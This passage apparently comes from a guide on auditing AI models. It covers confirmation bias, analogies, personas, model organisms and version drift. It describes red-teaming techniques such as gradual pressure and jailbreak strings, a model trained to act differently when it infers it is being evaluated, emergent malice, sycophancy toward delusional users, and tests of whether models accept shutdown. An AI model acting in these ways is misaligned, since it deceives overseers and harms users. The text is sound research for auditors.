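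People who saw the AI's suggestions with descriptions were more accurate than people working alone on the reviews (95% confidence interval 6 to 22 percentage points) and the birds (0 to 16 points). They were not more accurate on the satellite images, where people working alone already got about 90% right. On all three tasks, their overall accuracy was not significantly higher than that of people who saw the suggestions without descriptions. The experiment therefore gives clearer evidence for the benefit of suggestions and descriptions together than for the benefit of the descriptions themselves.

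The descriptions themselves helped most clearly with two similar woodpecker species. People who saw only the AI's suggestions did worse on these than people working alone, because they trusted the AI when it confused the two species. Descriptions removed this disadvantage. In the hotel review task, people had to decide whether each review was genuine or fake. The AI was right about only 20% of reviews with more than three exclamation marks, so anyone who always chose the opposite of its suggestion would have got 80% of these right. Yet the descriptions did not significantly improve people's performance on these reviews. Cabrera and his co-authors suspect that participants did not know what to do with the warning.

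This experiment measured how well people did the task but didn't measure how well they could predict the AI. An auditor who writes such descriptions can test both by asking readers to predict what the AI will do on a new case and then asking how they would respond.

### Confirmation bias

The AdaTest++ study provides the most direct evidence of confirmation bias in audits, but it included only six practitioners and did not measure how much the bias distorted their conclusions.

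Larger experiments have tested a related task, checking whether an AI's answer is true. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, the freelancers estimated how likely each answer was to be correct, read GPT-4's answer and its reasons, and estimated again. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate. They knew that GPT-4 was usually, but not always, right. Its actual accuracy was 75%.

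After their research, the freelancers were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. This was also true of people who could earn $15 for every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident in the conclusion whenever they found support for any of the claims behind it. That is plausible, but an unbiased person could also be misled. A wrong answer may contain several true statements, and someone who checks those first has a reason to trust it more. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need people to do the same research without seeing GPT-4's answer. Only ten people in the study worked without AI help, and their average accuracy was 73%, about the same as everyone else's.

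One possible remedy is to write down a forecast before each test. An auditor who has recorded an 80% chance that the airline's assistant will give in to a distressed customer can't later claim to have expected a refusal. But the freelancers recorded an estimate before seeing GPT-4's answer and still became more confident in its mistakes, so a written estimate is not enough to prevent the problem. It might reduce it, but the study can't show whether it did, because every participant wrote one.

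Another remedy is to have someone argue for the opposite conclusion. If the audit team believes that distress makes the assistant too generous, one member could argue that long messages do, and write tests to distinguish the two explanations. Recchia and his co-authors tested something similar with 192 crowdworkers, who discussed four difficult questions with GPT-3.5. Half the crowdworkers first read an argument by the AI for each of the two possible answers. Their final answers were 73% correct, compared with 69% for the others, but the researchers found no reliable overall benefit.

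The arguments did make people less willing to follow the AI. On average, discussing a question with it multiplied the odds people gave its preferred answer by about three if they had read both arguments, and by about five if they had not. In an exploratory comparison that needs confirmation, people who had read both arguments also did better on the questions the AI got wrong. Their probabilities were less accurate overall, with a Brier score of 0.376 against 0.329, presumably because the AI was usually right and they trusted it less. This trade-off could be worthwhile for an auditor looking for rare failures.

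A list of generic challenges may not work as well. Half of the freelancers received questions that GPT-4 had written to guide their research into its answer. They were correct 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others. Experts judged that only about 40% of the questions were likely to help a non-expert find the truth. An assigned counter-hypothesis probably needs to come from someone who knows enough to suggest a real alternative.

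### Anchoring on first impressions

The first few outputs an auditor sees may influence how they interpret later ones. Psychologists use the term "anchoring" for excessive reliance on a starting point. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this with 2,784 American crowdworkers, who checked greenhouse gas emissions figures suggested by an AI that had supposedly taken them from company reports. The researchers had actually written the suggestions. The first three were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half. Everyone then checked the same seven suggestions, four of which contained a mistake.

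In a large sample, the first three suggestions made no significant difference to how many later mistakes people caught or how many correct figures they rejected. This is reassuring, but participants could check every suggestion against a table on the same screen, so they didn't need an overall opinion of the AI. An auditor predicting how the airline's assistant will treat an untested request has no such table. People also missed many of the later mistakes, so some may not have noticed that the AI had begun with three errors. Beck and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people relied on a system more, and made more mistakes, when they saw its strengths before its weaknesses.

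Participants' existing opinions of AI seemed to matter more. Those who had viewed AI less favourably in a survey a week earlier caught more mistakes and were more accurate, although they also rejected more correct figures. They differed in other ways too, and Beck and his co-authors did not try to change anyone's attitude, so encouraging auditors to be sceptical might not have the same effect. An audit team could still include people with different expectations of the system and compare their findings.

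AI judges can also rely too heavily on the target's first answer. Hong and Roth counted how often their judges predicted that the target would repeat that answer. When GPT-4's first answer was wrong and a language model had written the changed question, explanations reduced these predictions by 20 to 30 percentage points. Explanations hardly reduced them when the change concerned an assumption behind the question. The target sometimes does repeat its first answer, so not all of these predictions were mistakes.

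An auditor can limit the effect of first impressions by giving the same outputs to several people in different random orders. The team can then also check whether people's conclusions depend on the order. A common proposal for AI auditors is to delay showing their verdicts, so that a person reads a conversation and records a judgement before seeing what the AI auditor concluded. Recchia and his co-authors mention this proposal from earlier research on biases in AI-assisted decisions, but they did not compare showing verdicts early with showing them late.

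Their results suggest that the person needs time to form a real opinion first. The crowdworkers who guessed before talking to GPT-3.5 were right only 55% of the time, so their first guesses gave them little reason to resist it. The ten people who did their own research without AI help reached 73%. If such a person and an AI that is right 75% of the time made their mistakes independently, they would agree on about 62% of two-choice questions, and their shared answer would be right 89% of the time. The remaining 38% would be the obvious cases to check again. In practice, some questions are difficult for both, so agreement would be less reliable.

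### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often think they understand how something works in more detail than they do, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. In a typical demonstration, people rate how well they understand a familiar object, such as a zip, and then try to write out how it works. They notice gaps in their understanding and lower their rating. A fluent explanation from an AI system could create the same illusion in an auditor, who might follow every sentence without noticing which questions the explanation leaves open.

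Hong and Roth's 28 volunteers showed a similar gap between confidence and ability, although the study did not test for this illusion directly. With explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy rose by only two percentage points. They did not rate their confidence as a probability, so some may have been too cautious before rather than too confident afterwards. They were also predicting single answers, not describing how GPT-4 worked, and they were not auditors. Still, an auditor who feels much better informed after reading an explanation should not assume that their predictions have improved as much.

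Auditors can write out what an explanation implies, just as people can write out how a zip works. If the airline's assistant says that it made an exception because of a bereavement, the auditor can list a dozen changed requests, such as a death two years ago, the death of a pet or a funeral that the customer chose not to attend. For each one, the auditor writes down the probability of an exception before and after reading the explanation, or notes that the explanation doesn't settle the matter. When an explanation about buying a Boeing 737 depended on a condition that the new question had changed, one of Hong and Roth's volunteers wrote that they were not sure what the robot would now think, which was more useful than a confident guess.

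The auditor then runs the requests and compares the two sets of forecasts. If the later ones are more confident but no more accurate, the auditor should go back to the earlier ones. Hong and Roth's experiment shows that researchers can measure this gap between confidence and accuracy, but it did not test whether people predict better after seeing their own gap.

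## When do comparisons with people or other models help, and when do they mislead?

When auditors have no test result for a situation, they often predict the system's behaviour by comparing it to something more familiar. One auditor may think of an airline's AI assistant as a new employee, another as last year's assistant with better grammar. Either comparison lets the auditor make predictions before anyone has checked whether the two are alike in the ways that matter.

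### Analogy as inference

The psychologist Dedre Gentner described how such comparisons work in her 1983 theory of structure mapping. A person matches the parts of a familiar case with the parts of a new one, and carries over the relations between the parts rather than their individual features. When people compare an atom to the solar system, they match the nucleus to the sun and the electrons to the planets. They carry over the relation "revolves around" but not the sun's heat or colour. People are also more likely to carry over relations that form a connected system, such as an attraction that causes the revolving, than isolated facts.

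Each relation carried over from a familiar case is a guess about the new one, and the guess is likely to be right if whatever produces the relation in the familiar case also operates in the new one. Electrons do not travel in planet-like orbits, because the laws that produce those orbits do not govern electrons.

An auditor can test an analogy by naming what the system is being compared to, listing the relations that should carry over, deriving a prediction that would fail if the analogy were wrong, and testing it. For example, an auditor might compare an assistant to a new employee. An employee who understands the refund rule applies it however the customer words the request, and an employee whom a supervisor corrects on Monday gets it right on Tuesday. The second relation depends on memory, so an assistant that keeps nothing between conversations will repeat the mistake. The auditor can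 check this by correcting the assistant once and asking again in a new conversation. If it repeats the mistake, the auditor drops this relation but can keep the first until a test contradicts it. Predicting that the assistant will be polite would be useless, because almost any comparison would lead to the same prediction.

### The metaphors of red-teamers

Red-teamers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, interviewed 28 people who were doing this to language models in December 2022 and January 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. They identified 12 strategies and 35 techniques. The approaches they noted included staging a fictional setting, distracting the model, adding urgency and using the kinds of persuasion that work on people.

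They also collected the participants' metaphors. The most common was a fortress with walls, guards and backdoors, followed by an object in space that one can push into a corner. Others described a vehicle to steer or hijack, a material to bend, a captive to subdue, or a deity to invoke.

These metaphors suggest different tests. If the model is like a fortress, a weakness is a gap in a particular place, and closing it solves the problem. An auditor can check this by repeating a blocked attack in new words. If the model is more like an object that people push around, ten turns of gradual pressure should achieve what a single request does not. An auditor can check this by making the same final request with and without those ten turns. One participant first described the model's ethics as a layer on top of it, then corrected himself and said that its makers had baked them in. Only the first description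 suggests that the ethics might come off and leave the rest of the model intact.

Some participants gave up on explanation and spoke of magic or alchemy. One rejected the word "toolbox" because people know what a tool does, and preferred a "pile of powders and potions". He thought this attitude kept people honest about how little they understood. The comparison is a sensible warning against overconfidence, but it doesn't help anyone predict the next output. Most participants also kept no structured record of what they had tried.

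Experience with older systems could also mislead. A professional red-teamer said their team began with an academic framework for attacking machine learning models, but started over when the output was text instead of a number. They eventually collected tricks, much as people on Twitter did. Developers kept changing the models, so a prompt that worked one day might fail the next.

Inie and colleagues described the activity but did not measure which metaphors led to more successful attacks. Their participants were mostly people who published their attacks, and the models they attacked are now several generations old. The interviews are therefore a useful source of analogies to test, but they provide little evidence of which analogies fit current systems.

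### People as the source

Researchers compare models to people so routinely that they may not notice. Ibrahim and Cheng (2026), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, measured how often this happens in research abstracts. For each sentence about a "system", "network" or "model", they had a small language model estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit in its place better than "it". The score is

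A = log [P(he or she) / P(it)]

and an abstract counts as anthropomorphic if at least one sentence scores above zero. In computational linguistics, the share of such abstracts rose from 5% in 2007 to 11% in 2022. For papers about large language models, the article's text reports a rise from over 40% in January 2023 to 48% in December 2024. But its chart shows values of roughly 30% or less, so the upward trend is more reliable than the percentages.

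This is a measure of wording. A researcher can write that a model "knows" something as shorthand, without expecting it to act like a person. Ibrahim and Cheng are more concerned with the assumptions behind the words, and they question five of them:

| Area | Assumption | One alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Methods that resemble human language and reasoning work best | Let the model process raw bytes, or reason in its internal numbers instead of words |
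| Alignment | To be safe and helpful, a model should reason about human values | Specify what each role requires and keep outputs within set limits |
| Evaluation | Tests should measure models the way they measure people | Design tests around weaknesses specific to models |
| Understanding behaviour | Human-like behaviour calls for human-like judgements and intentions | Treat the behaviour as a simulation that depends on context |
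| Use | Talking to a model is like talking to a person | Give users structured inputs and guided steps |

The assumption about evaluation affects auditors most directly because abilities that occur together in people may not occur together in a model, as the survey by Vafa et al. suggested.

Ibrahim and Cheng recommend an approach by the cognitive scientist Thomas McCoy and colleagues, who start from the problem the model was trained to solve. A language model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, so it should do better on tasks and wordings that are common in that text. McCoy's team found this pattern in models up to o1, OpenAI's reasoning model from 2024. Newer models need a fresh test, which is easy to design. If the airline charges extra for any item over 23 kg, an employee who knows the rule will apply it equally well to a suitcase and a boxed harpsichord. If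 the assistant makes more mistakes with the harpsichord, the comparison with an employee fails at that point, which supports comparing the assistant with a text predictor instead.

Signs of feeling need the same treatment. Researchers who look for hidden misalignment sometimes treat expressions of discomfort or hesitation as evidence of it, but Ibrahim and Cheng point out that the model may simply have picked up such language in training. An auditor can compare how often the assistant's hesitant and confident replies lead to wrongful refunds. If the hesitant ones do so more often, hesitation is a useful warning sign, whatever causes it.

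### Borrowing psychology's methods

Some researchers want more psychology in evaluation. In *Machine Psychometrics*, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) warn against dismissing any psychological organisation in a machine because it isn't biological, and against inferring a human-like inner life from fluent behaviour. They propose measuring stable tendencies, such as how easily a model gives in to a confident but mistaken user, and reporting a profile for each version instead of a single score. Both work for a company, Evolutionairy AI. Their paper is a proposal, so the case for it depends mainly on whether the methods suit the problem.

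Signal detection theory, one of the methods they recommend, does suit it. It separates how well someone can tell two kinds of case apart from how readily they say yes. Suppose one version of the airline's assistant grants 90% of permitted refunds and 20% of forbidden ones, while another grants 70% and 5%. The second looks more careful. To compare them, convert each percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve and subtract the forbidden from the permitted:

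- Version A: 1.28 − (−0.84) = 2.12
- Version B: 0.52 − (−1.64) = 2.16 (2.17 before rounding)

The two versions distinguish permitted from forbidden refunds about equally well, but B is less willing to grant either. An auditor who saw only the drop in forbidden refunds might wrongly conclude that B understands the rules better. The calculation assumes that the evidence behind both kinds of decision follows bell curves of equal width, but it doesn't depend on any claim about feelings or consciousness.

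Borrowing the name of a psychological trait can bring in more assumptions than borrowing psychologists' methods. If an auditor calls a model "suggestible" because it gives in to leading questions, readers may expect it to give in to flattery and group pressure as well. Psychologists say a test has construct validity if it measures the trait it is named for. Evidence that a questionnaire is valid in this sense for people does not automatically apply to a model, so the auditor has to test flattery and group pressure separately.

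### A character being played

Auditors can also compare a model to a character in a story. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) bases this comparison on the fact that language models continue text plausibly. If the text opens with a description of a helpful assistant, a plausible continuation is what such an assistant would say. The conversation then becomes part of the text and can extend or overwrite the original description. For example, a user who writes like someone in a love triangle may get replies that fit a rejected lover.

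An actor is still not quite the right comparison, because an actor settles on a part in advance. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate the difference with the game of 20 questions. A person thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a model asked to do the same gives answers consistent with its earlier ones without having chosen an object. If the player gives up, asks for the answer and regenerates that reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits the earlier answers equally well. This is a good test, since someone who had an object in mind would name the same one each time. As Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge, a system that writes hidden notes before answering can record an object and stick to it, so the result depends on the system's design as well as the model.

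Auditors can distinguish three kinds of false statement by regenerating a reply many times and varying what the customer knows. If the assistant is making up a baggage fee, 20 regenerated replies might give £35, £50 and £80. If it learned a fee that is now out of date, it should give the same wrong figure almost every time. If it is playing a dishonest character, its answers may also be stable in one context, but they should change with what the customer already knows. In one example, a model playing a crooked car dealer lies about the car's age to a buyer who knows only the mileage, and about the mileage to a buyer who knows only the age. An auditor can expose this by playing both buyers. A setting that reduces randomness can make an invented answer look stable, so the auditor should check the settings first.

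Shanahan and colleagues limited their account to base models, which developers have trained to predict text but not yet to behave as assistants. They did not know how well it would hold after further training. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at the AI developer Anthropic, have since addressed this gap in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that a model learns many characters from its original training text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant.

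Marks and colleagues' account explains why a model trained to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests also began to express a wish to harm people. Someone who secretly sabotages code is more likely to be malicious in general, so the training made a malicious character more probable. If the training requests explicitly ask for insecure code, writing it is only obedience, so the broader malice should not appear, and in the experiments it did not. A theory based only on the code would have predicted the same effect in both cases, so the comparison is a demanding test. But the results were already known when Marks and colleagues explained them, which makes them weaker evidence than a successful forecast.

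*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) measures how far a model's character carries over when it adopts a persona. It compares the preferences of Google's Gemma-3-27B among 500 tasks with and without 15 different persona descriptions. The study then selected personas that shifted these preferences measurably, so its set can't show how often a random persona would have such an effect. The shifts still give an auditor a reason to repeat tests if the airline turns its plain assistant into "Captain Sky", a jovial pilot.

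*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) goes further and looks for a formula. The researchers trained models to show a persona on one topic, then compared how often it appeared there and on other topics. When they updated the whole model, the two rates often followed a straight line after conversion to standard deviations on a bell curve:

rate on new topic (converted) = a + b × rate on training topic (converted)

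With made-up values of a = −0.5 and b = 0.5, a persona that appears in 84% of answers on the training topic would appear in 50% on the new one, and a rate of 50% would become 31%. For a sycophantic persona, one that flatters and agrees too readily, the two rates were close to equal across four pairs of topics. For an unsafe persona, the line was steeper when the researchers changed only the model's earlier layers. So an auditor who knows only how often a persona appears on one topic can't assume that another model's formula will apply.

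### The reply from defenders of human comparison

Defenders of human comparison can point out that a model learned from human writing, so its behaviour may share causes with human behaviour even though it has no body or childhood. According to Marks and colleagues, predicting what a character in a story will do next requires some account of what that character wants and believes, and training then applies the same mechanisms to the Assistant. They recommend reasoning about the Assistant's psychology while being cautious about attributing beliefs or goals to the underlying network. Ibrahim and Cheng also accept that some human comparison may be inevitable and even desirable because models learn from human writing, and they want to add other approaches rather than ban such comparisons.

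*Whether, Not Which* (2026) provides supporting evidence from inside models. It used test texts, designed with clinical expertise, that conveyed emotion without naming it. These showed that models register that a text is emotional separately from identifying which emotion it expresses, a distinction that standard language-processing methods had missed. The researchers could detect emotion equally well in the activations of base models and of models with later training, as one would expect if the original training text was the source. These results are a good reason to use psychologists' knowledge when designing tests, but they don't show that emotion leads to the same actions in a model as in a person.

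Models also make mistakes that few people would make. Some have ranked 9.11 above 9.9, and researchers have found strings of near-gibberish that make models comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues attribute such behaviour to the network's limited ability to portray the Assistant, much as an author who doesn't know the boiling point of water can't write a character who does. That may be right, but it makes the theory harder to test, because human-like behaviour then supports the theory while strange behaviour can be explained as a failure to portray the Assistant. To test it, an auditor needs to know in advance which to expect. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their theory covers.

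### Concepts with no human counterpart

In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) raise a more radical objection, that a model may use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. They imagine an internal feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a misleading cadence in music, an exception that changes a legal rule, and a late branch in a computer program. "Expectation violation" roughly describes all of these, but the model might be tracking something more exact.

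Part of their argument relies on counting. If a network can be in N internal states, there are 2^N ways to divide those states into two groups. Even ten states allow 1,024 divisions, and a real network has vastly more states, so people could never describe every division briefly. But most of these divisions are arbitrary and play no part in what the model does. The count allows for alien concepts but doesn't show that any exist, and Pierucci and colleagues treat whether they exist as an open empirical question.

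Pierucci and colleagues are more persuasive about how researchers search. A typical study starts with a human concept, such as deception or refusal, collects labelled examples and looks for a matching pattern in the network. Such studies will mostly find familiar concepts, even if the network also contains unfamiliar ones. Pierucci and colleagues suggest first looking for patterns that recur and that change the output when researchers alter them, and then asking what those patterns mean.

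The disagreement with Marks and colleagues matters in practice because they expect dangerous behaviour to have recognisable causes such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. An auditor without access to the network can still look for signs of a missing concept. Suppose the team has labelled the airline's conversations by distress, length, language and every other feature it can think of. If a statistical predictor given the raw conversations still forecasts wrongful refunds much better than one given only the labels, the team has missed something. This may be an ordinary feature that nobody thought to label, so the team should look for one before concluding that the concept is alien.

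### An earlier or related model

The target shares more of the causes of its behaviour with other AI systems than with people. Two assistants may have the same underlying model, similar training data or the same developer. An auditor who has examined a hotel's assistant can reasonably expect similar arithmetic mistakes and a similar command of Polish from the airline's assistant if both use the same model. Refund behaviour is much less likely to carry over, because it depends heavily on each company's instructions.

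Researchers disagree about how similar separately trained models become. Pierucci and colleagues describe a hypothesis that models come to represent the world in the same way as they grow more capable. A later analysis that corrected for model size found much weaker evidence of overall convergence, although models still tended to agree about which items are most similar. Even if two models represented a request identically, they could respond differently because they had different instructions.

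The auditor also has to decide how much the first guess should count. Suppose the hotel's assistant broke its refund rules in 4 of 1,000 tests, and the airline's assistant breaks its own in 6 of 200. The auditor can treat the hotel result as if it were a certain number of tests on the airline's assistant:

| Weight given to the hotel result | Estimated rate for the airline |
|---|---|
| None | 6/200 = 3.0% |
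| 100 tests | (0.4 + 6)/(100 + 200) = 2.1% |
| All 1,000 tests | (4 + 6)/(1,000 + 200) = 0.8% |

Giving the hotel's results full weight makes the airline's assistant look almost four times safer than its own tests suggest. If the assistant's true failure rate were the hotel's 0.4%, fewer than one in 5,000 sets of 200 independent tests would produce six or more failures. The auditor should therefore drop the comparison for refunds rather than average the two results. A developer who uses the previous version's rate of misbehaviour to forecast the next version's should be equally cautious.

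### Model organisms

Researchers sometimes build the comparison case themselves by training a model to have a known trait. Such a model is called a model organism, after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of people. Marks and colleagues describe an example in which researchers trained a model on documents stating that it adds type hints, a kind of label in Python code, only during evaluations. The model then began to add them when it was told, or could infer, that it was under evaluation. Because researchers know which trait they trained into a model organism, they can check whether an auditing method finds it. AuditBench uses a collection of these models to compare AI auditors.

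When a method finds a trait that researchers planted in a model, auditors may infer that it would find the same kind of trait in an ordinary model. That inference holds only if the planted trait resembles the natural one in whatever makes it detectable. Two models might both deceive users, one because researchers trained it on a few thousand examples of deception, and the other because honesty sometimes lowered its score during months of training on other tasks. The planted trait could be easier to find if the special training left an unusually clear trace, or harder to find if the researchers trained the model to deny it.

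The insecure-code experiment provides some evidence of a resemblance. Nobody trained that model to want to harm people, so its malice was a side effect, as a natural trait might be. In a related study of GPT-4o, researchers found an internal feature that strongly controlled this kind of malice and was also active when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters. The malice therefore seems to draw on something the model had already learned from ordinary text. But Marks and colleagues warn that reused features may be easier to interpret than new ones, so current methods may overlook traits that work differently.

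An auditor can test whether results from models with planted traits apply to ordinary models by varying how the trait gets into the model. Researchers could plant the same trait through documents in one model and through examples in another, and produce it as a side effect of other training in a third. If a method finds the trait only in the first model, it probably detects traces of training on documents, and its success is weak evidence that it would work on ordinary models. If it finds the trait in all three, the comparison is stronger, though the auditor would still want to try the method on an ordinary model whose unwanted behaviour users had already discovered.

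## How can an auditor find out what changed between two versions?

Developers usually replace a model because the new one does better on their tests, but an auditor who knew the old model well may predict the new one badly. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with an imaginary doctor who uses an AI system to predict which patients will have to return to hospital. The system is right 95% of the time, and after a year the doctor has learned that she can trust it about elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is right 98% of the time but makes mistakes about elderly patients, so the doctor's mental model of the system becomes less accurate.

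### Compatibility of updates

Bansal and colleagues measure this problem with a compatibility score, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version gets right

Suppose an auditor gives two versions of the airline's assistant the same 100 requests, and the number of correct answers rises from 80 to 90:

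| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Old version wrong | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Eight of the old version's 80 successes now fail, so compatibility is 72/80, or 0.90. The new version also gets 90% of the old failures right (18 of 20), so knowing that the old version handled a request correctly doesn't help the auditor predict whether the new one will. The new version makes only ten mistakes in total, so the score could not have been lower than 70/80, or 0.875. An auditor should compare a compatibility score with the new version's overall accuracy before calling the score good.

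The score also leaves out old failures that now succeed. An auditor who expected every request to turn out as before would be wrong about 26 of the 100, including the 18 improvements. Missing the improvements can cost money too, for example if the airline keeps giving its staff requests that the assistant could now handle.

Bansal and colleagues studied how people cope with updates by paying online workers to play a game with an AI helper called Marvin. In each of 150 rounds, Marvin classified an object as defective or not. Players who accepted its answer gained 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. They could instead have the correct answer computed, which earned them nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, and its mistakes followed a pattern that players could learn, such as being wrong about all blue squares.

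Halfway through, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. When it failed only on small blue squares, players earned more. When its mistakes followed a new pattern, players earned less than they would have with the old Marvin, because they had to learn the new pattern. A player who knows the original pattern earns an average of 3.2 cents a round, but this falls to 0.2 cents if all the new mistakes are on objects the player still trusts Marvin to judge.

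Bansal and colleagues also trained pairs of real classifiers to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans. The newer classifier in each pair learned from 5,000 examples instead of 200. It always predicted better overall, but compatibility scores were only 0.40 to 0.76. Few updates involve such a large increase in training data, so these scores may be unusually low.

Language models have the same problem. *MUSCLE* (2024) reports many "negative flips", cases that an old version got right and a new one gets wrong, including in updates within the Llama and Phi families. They were more common when the overall improvement was small, so an auditor needs to re-test even when the average score has hardly moved. Developers can reduce these failures by penalising mistakes during training on cases that the old version got right. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI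 Teams*, found that this made updates more compatible and still accurate.

### Comparing versions on the same questions

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared how the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered the same questions. This early comparison shows that a model's behaviour can change a lot in a few months, and that the change is easy to misread. The table shows some of the results.

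| Task | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly says whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| Writes code that passes the tests as written | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |
| Same code after removal of surrounding text | 52% | 70% | 46% | 48% |
| Answers a sensitive question directly | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |

Half of the numbers in the first task were prime, and in June GPT-4 called nearly every number composite. It would have scored close to 100% on a test with only composite numbers and close to 0% on one with only primes. The prompt asked it to think step by step, but its average response had shrunk from 638 characters to four.

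The drop in working code had a different cause. In June, GPT-4 put formatting marks around its code, and the testing program rejected them. Once the researchers removed the marks, GPT-4's code passed more often than in March. The update still caused failures for a company whose software ran the code automatically, but an auditor who told that company GPT-4 had become worse at programming would have given it the wrong explanation.

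A stable average can also hide many changes. On questions from an American medical exam, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by only 0.8 percentage points, but 27.9% of its answers changed. Some such changes are random. In an opinion survey, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers differed between the March and June versions. The researchers ran each version twice to measure the random variation. Answers differed between runs on 2.8% of questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, so randomness could account for only a small part of the 27%.

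Testing regularly helps an auditor find when a change happened. *ChatLog* (2023) tracked ChatGPT's scores over several months and found notable changes from March to April and from June to July, but little change in between. On a test of recognising emotions in text, ChatGPT's score rose from 24.9% in June to 28.9% in July, then fell to 25.1% by September. An auditor who tested only in June and September would have missed the rise and fall.

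### A reversal behind one name

More recently, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) found a larger change in a system whose name had stayed the same. The study looked at how ChatGPT responds to people with delusional or conspiratorial ideas, using a language model to play the user in 20-turn conversations. Graders counted harmful behaviours, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, and helpful ones, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help, and rated how strong each was.

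In mid-August 2025, the SpiralBench benchmark tested GPT-5 through OpenAI's API, where the model was named "gpt-5-chat-latest". Kirgis and colleagues repeated 14 of the conversations in early October, using the same model name. Harmful behaviour had outweighed helpful behaviour by about ten to one in August, but by October the ratio had roughly reversed.

The older GPT-4o behaved much the same in both months, which makes it less likely that a difference in procedure caused the reversal. Still, there were only 14 conversations each time, an AI played the user, and another AI graded the replies for this comparison. The study is good evidence of a large change but not of its exact size, and the outputs don't show what OpenAI changed.

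Kirgis and colleagues also compared the API with the chat interface that most people use. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the chat interface, whereas GPT-5 showed somewhat less through the API than in the chat interface. When both models ran in the chat interface, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour as GPT-5. An auditor who tested the old version in one interface and the new version in the other could easily mistake a difference between interfaces for an effect of the update.

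Even there, averages hid a difference in timing. Over a whole conversation, the two models suggested outside help about equally often, but GPT-4o did so mostly near the beginning, while GPT-5 did so increasingly as the conversation went on. If a user's delusion grows over an hour, when the model suggests help could matter more than how often it does.

### Is the difference larger than chance?

A reversal from ten to one is hard to mistake for noise, but many reported changes are far smaller. Suppose the old version gives a harmful reply in 0.4% of tests and the new one in 0.9%. The rate has more than doubled, but if each figure comes from 1,000 replies, the auditor has found four harmful replies from one version and nine from the other. The standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary by chance, is

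√(0.004 × 0.996/1,000 + 0.009 × 0.991/1,000) ≈ 0.0036

or 0.36 percentage points. The increase of 0.5 points is therefore only about 1.4 standard errors, and researchers usually want about two before they call a change real. If the two versions had the same underlying rate, 13 harmful replies would split at least as unevenly as nine to four about 27% of the time.

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) calculates that an auditor would need about 4,000 independent replies from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting this increase. Replies to different wordings of one question are not independent. In his data, this dependence made the variance of a comparison up to three times as large, which would reduce the 1.4 standard errors to as little as 0.8.

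Kaplan's October 2026 study uses "disposition drift" for changes in a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting shutdown. He measures it much as a laboratory checks its scales, by weighing the same object twice, weighing objects of known weight, and stating the smallest difference the scales can detect. His method combines four techniques:

- Paired questions: both versions answer the same questions, and the auditor compares their answers question by question.
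- Null tests: one version answers everything twice, so any difference between the two sets of answers is noise.
- Known doses: the researcher deliberately changes a model by different amounts and checks whether the test detects each change.
- Bounds on "no change": when the test finds nothing, the researcher reports how large a change it could have missed.

Pairing improves precision when the versions tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. In the airline example, the ten-point improvement would have a standard error of five points if each version had answered a different set of 100 requests. If both had answered the same set, and the new version had kept all 80 old successes and fixed ten failures, pairing would reduce the error to three points. If the new version had instead fixed 18 failures but failed on eight requests the old one got right, the error would stay at five points,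 because the two versions' results would be unrelated.

### Measuring drift of a known size

Kaplan wrote two sets of questions, or batteries, and took a third from HarmBench, a standard benchmark. The self-interest battery tests whether a model declines resources, access or independence that its task doesn't require. The oversight battery tests whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each has 30 questions in six wordings. The HarmBench battery has 35 clearly harmful requests, which the model should refuse. Another language model judged whether each reply was acceptable.

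He tested two small open models. Qwen3.5-9B can reason in writing before it answers, while Llama 3.1 8B has no such reasoning phase. He trained copies of each on 6,000 medical questions and set the share of answers that gave subtly harmful advice. He then compared each copy with one trained only on correct advice, because even harmless training can change a model. Training on correct advice alone lowered Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests by 19 percentage points, although he had not planned that comparison.

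The null test worked as it should. Two sets of answers from the same copy typically differed by about three points on self-interest, and the 95% confidence interval excluded zero in two of 40 such comparisons, the number expected by chance. In the comparisons that Kaplan analysed, the AI scorer accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variation, and the models' own randomness accounted for most of the rest. Asking more questions would therefore improve precision more than finding a better scorer.

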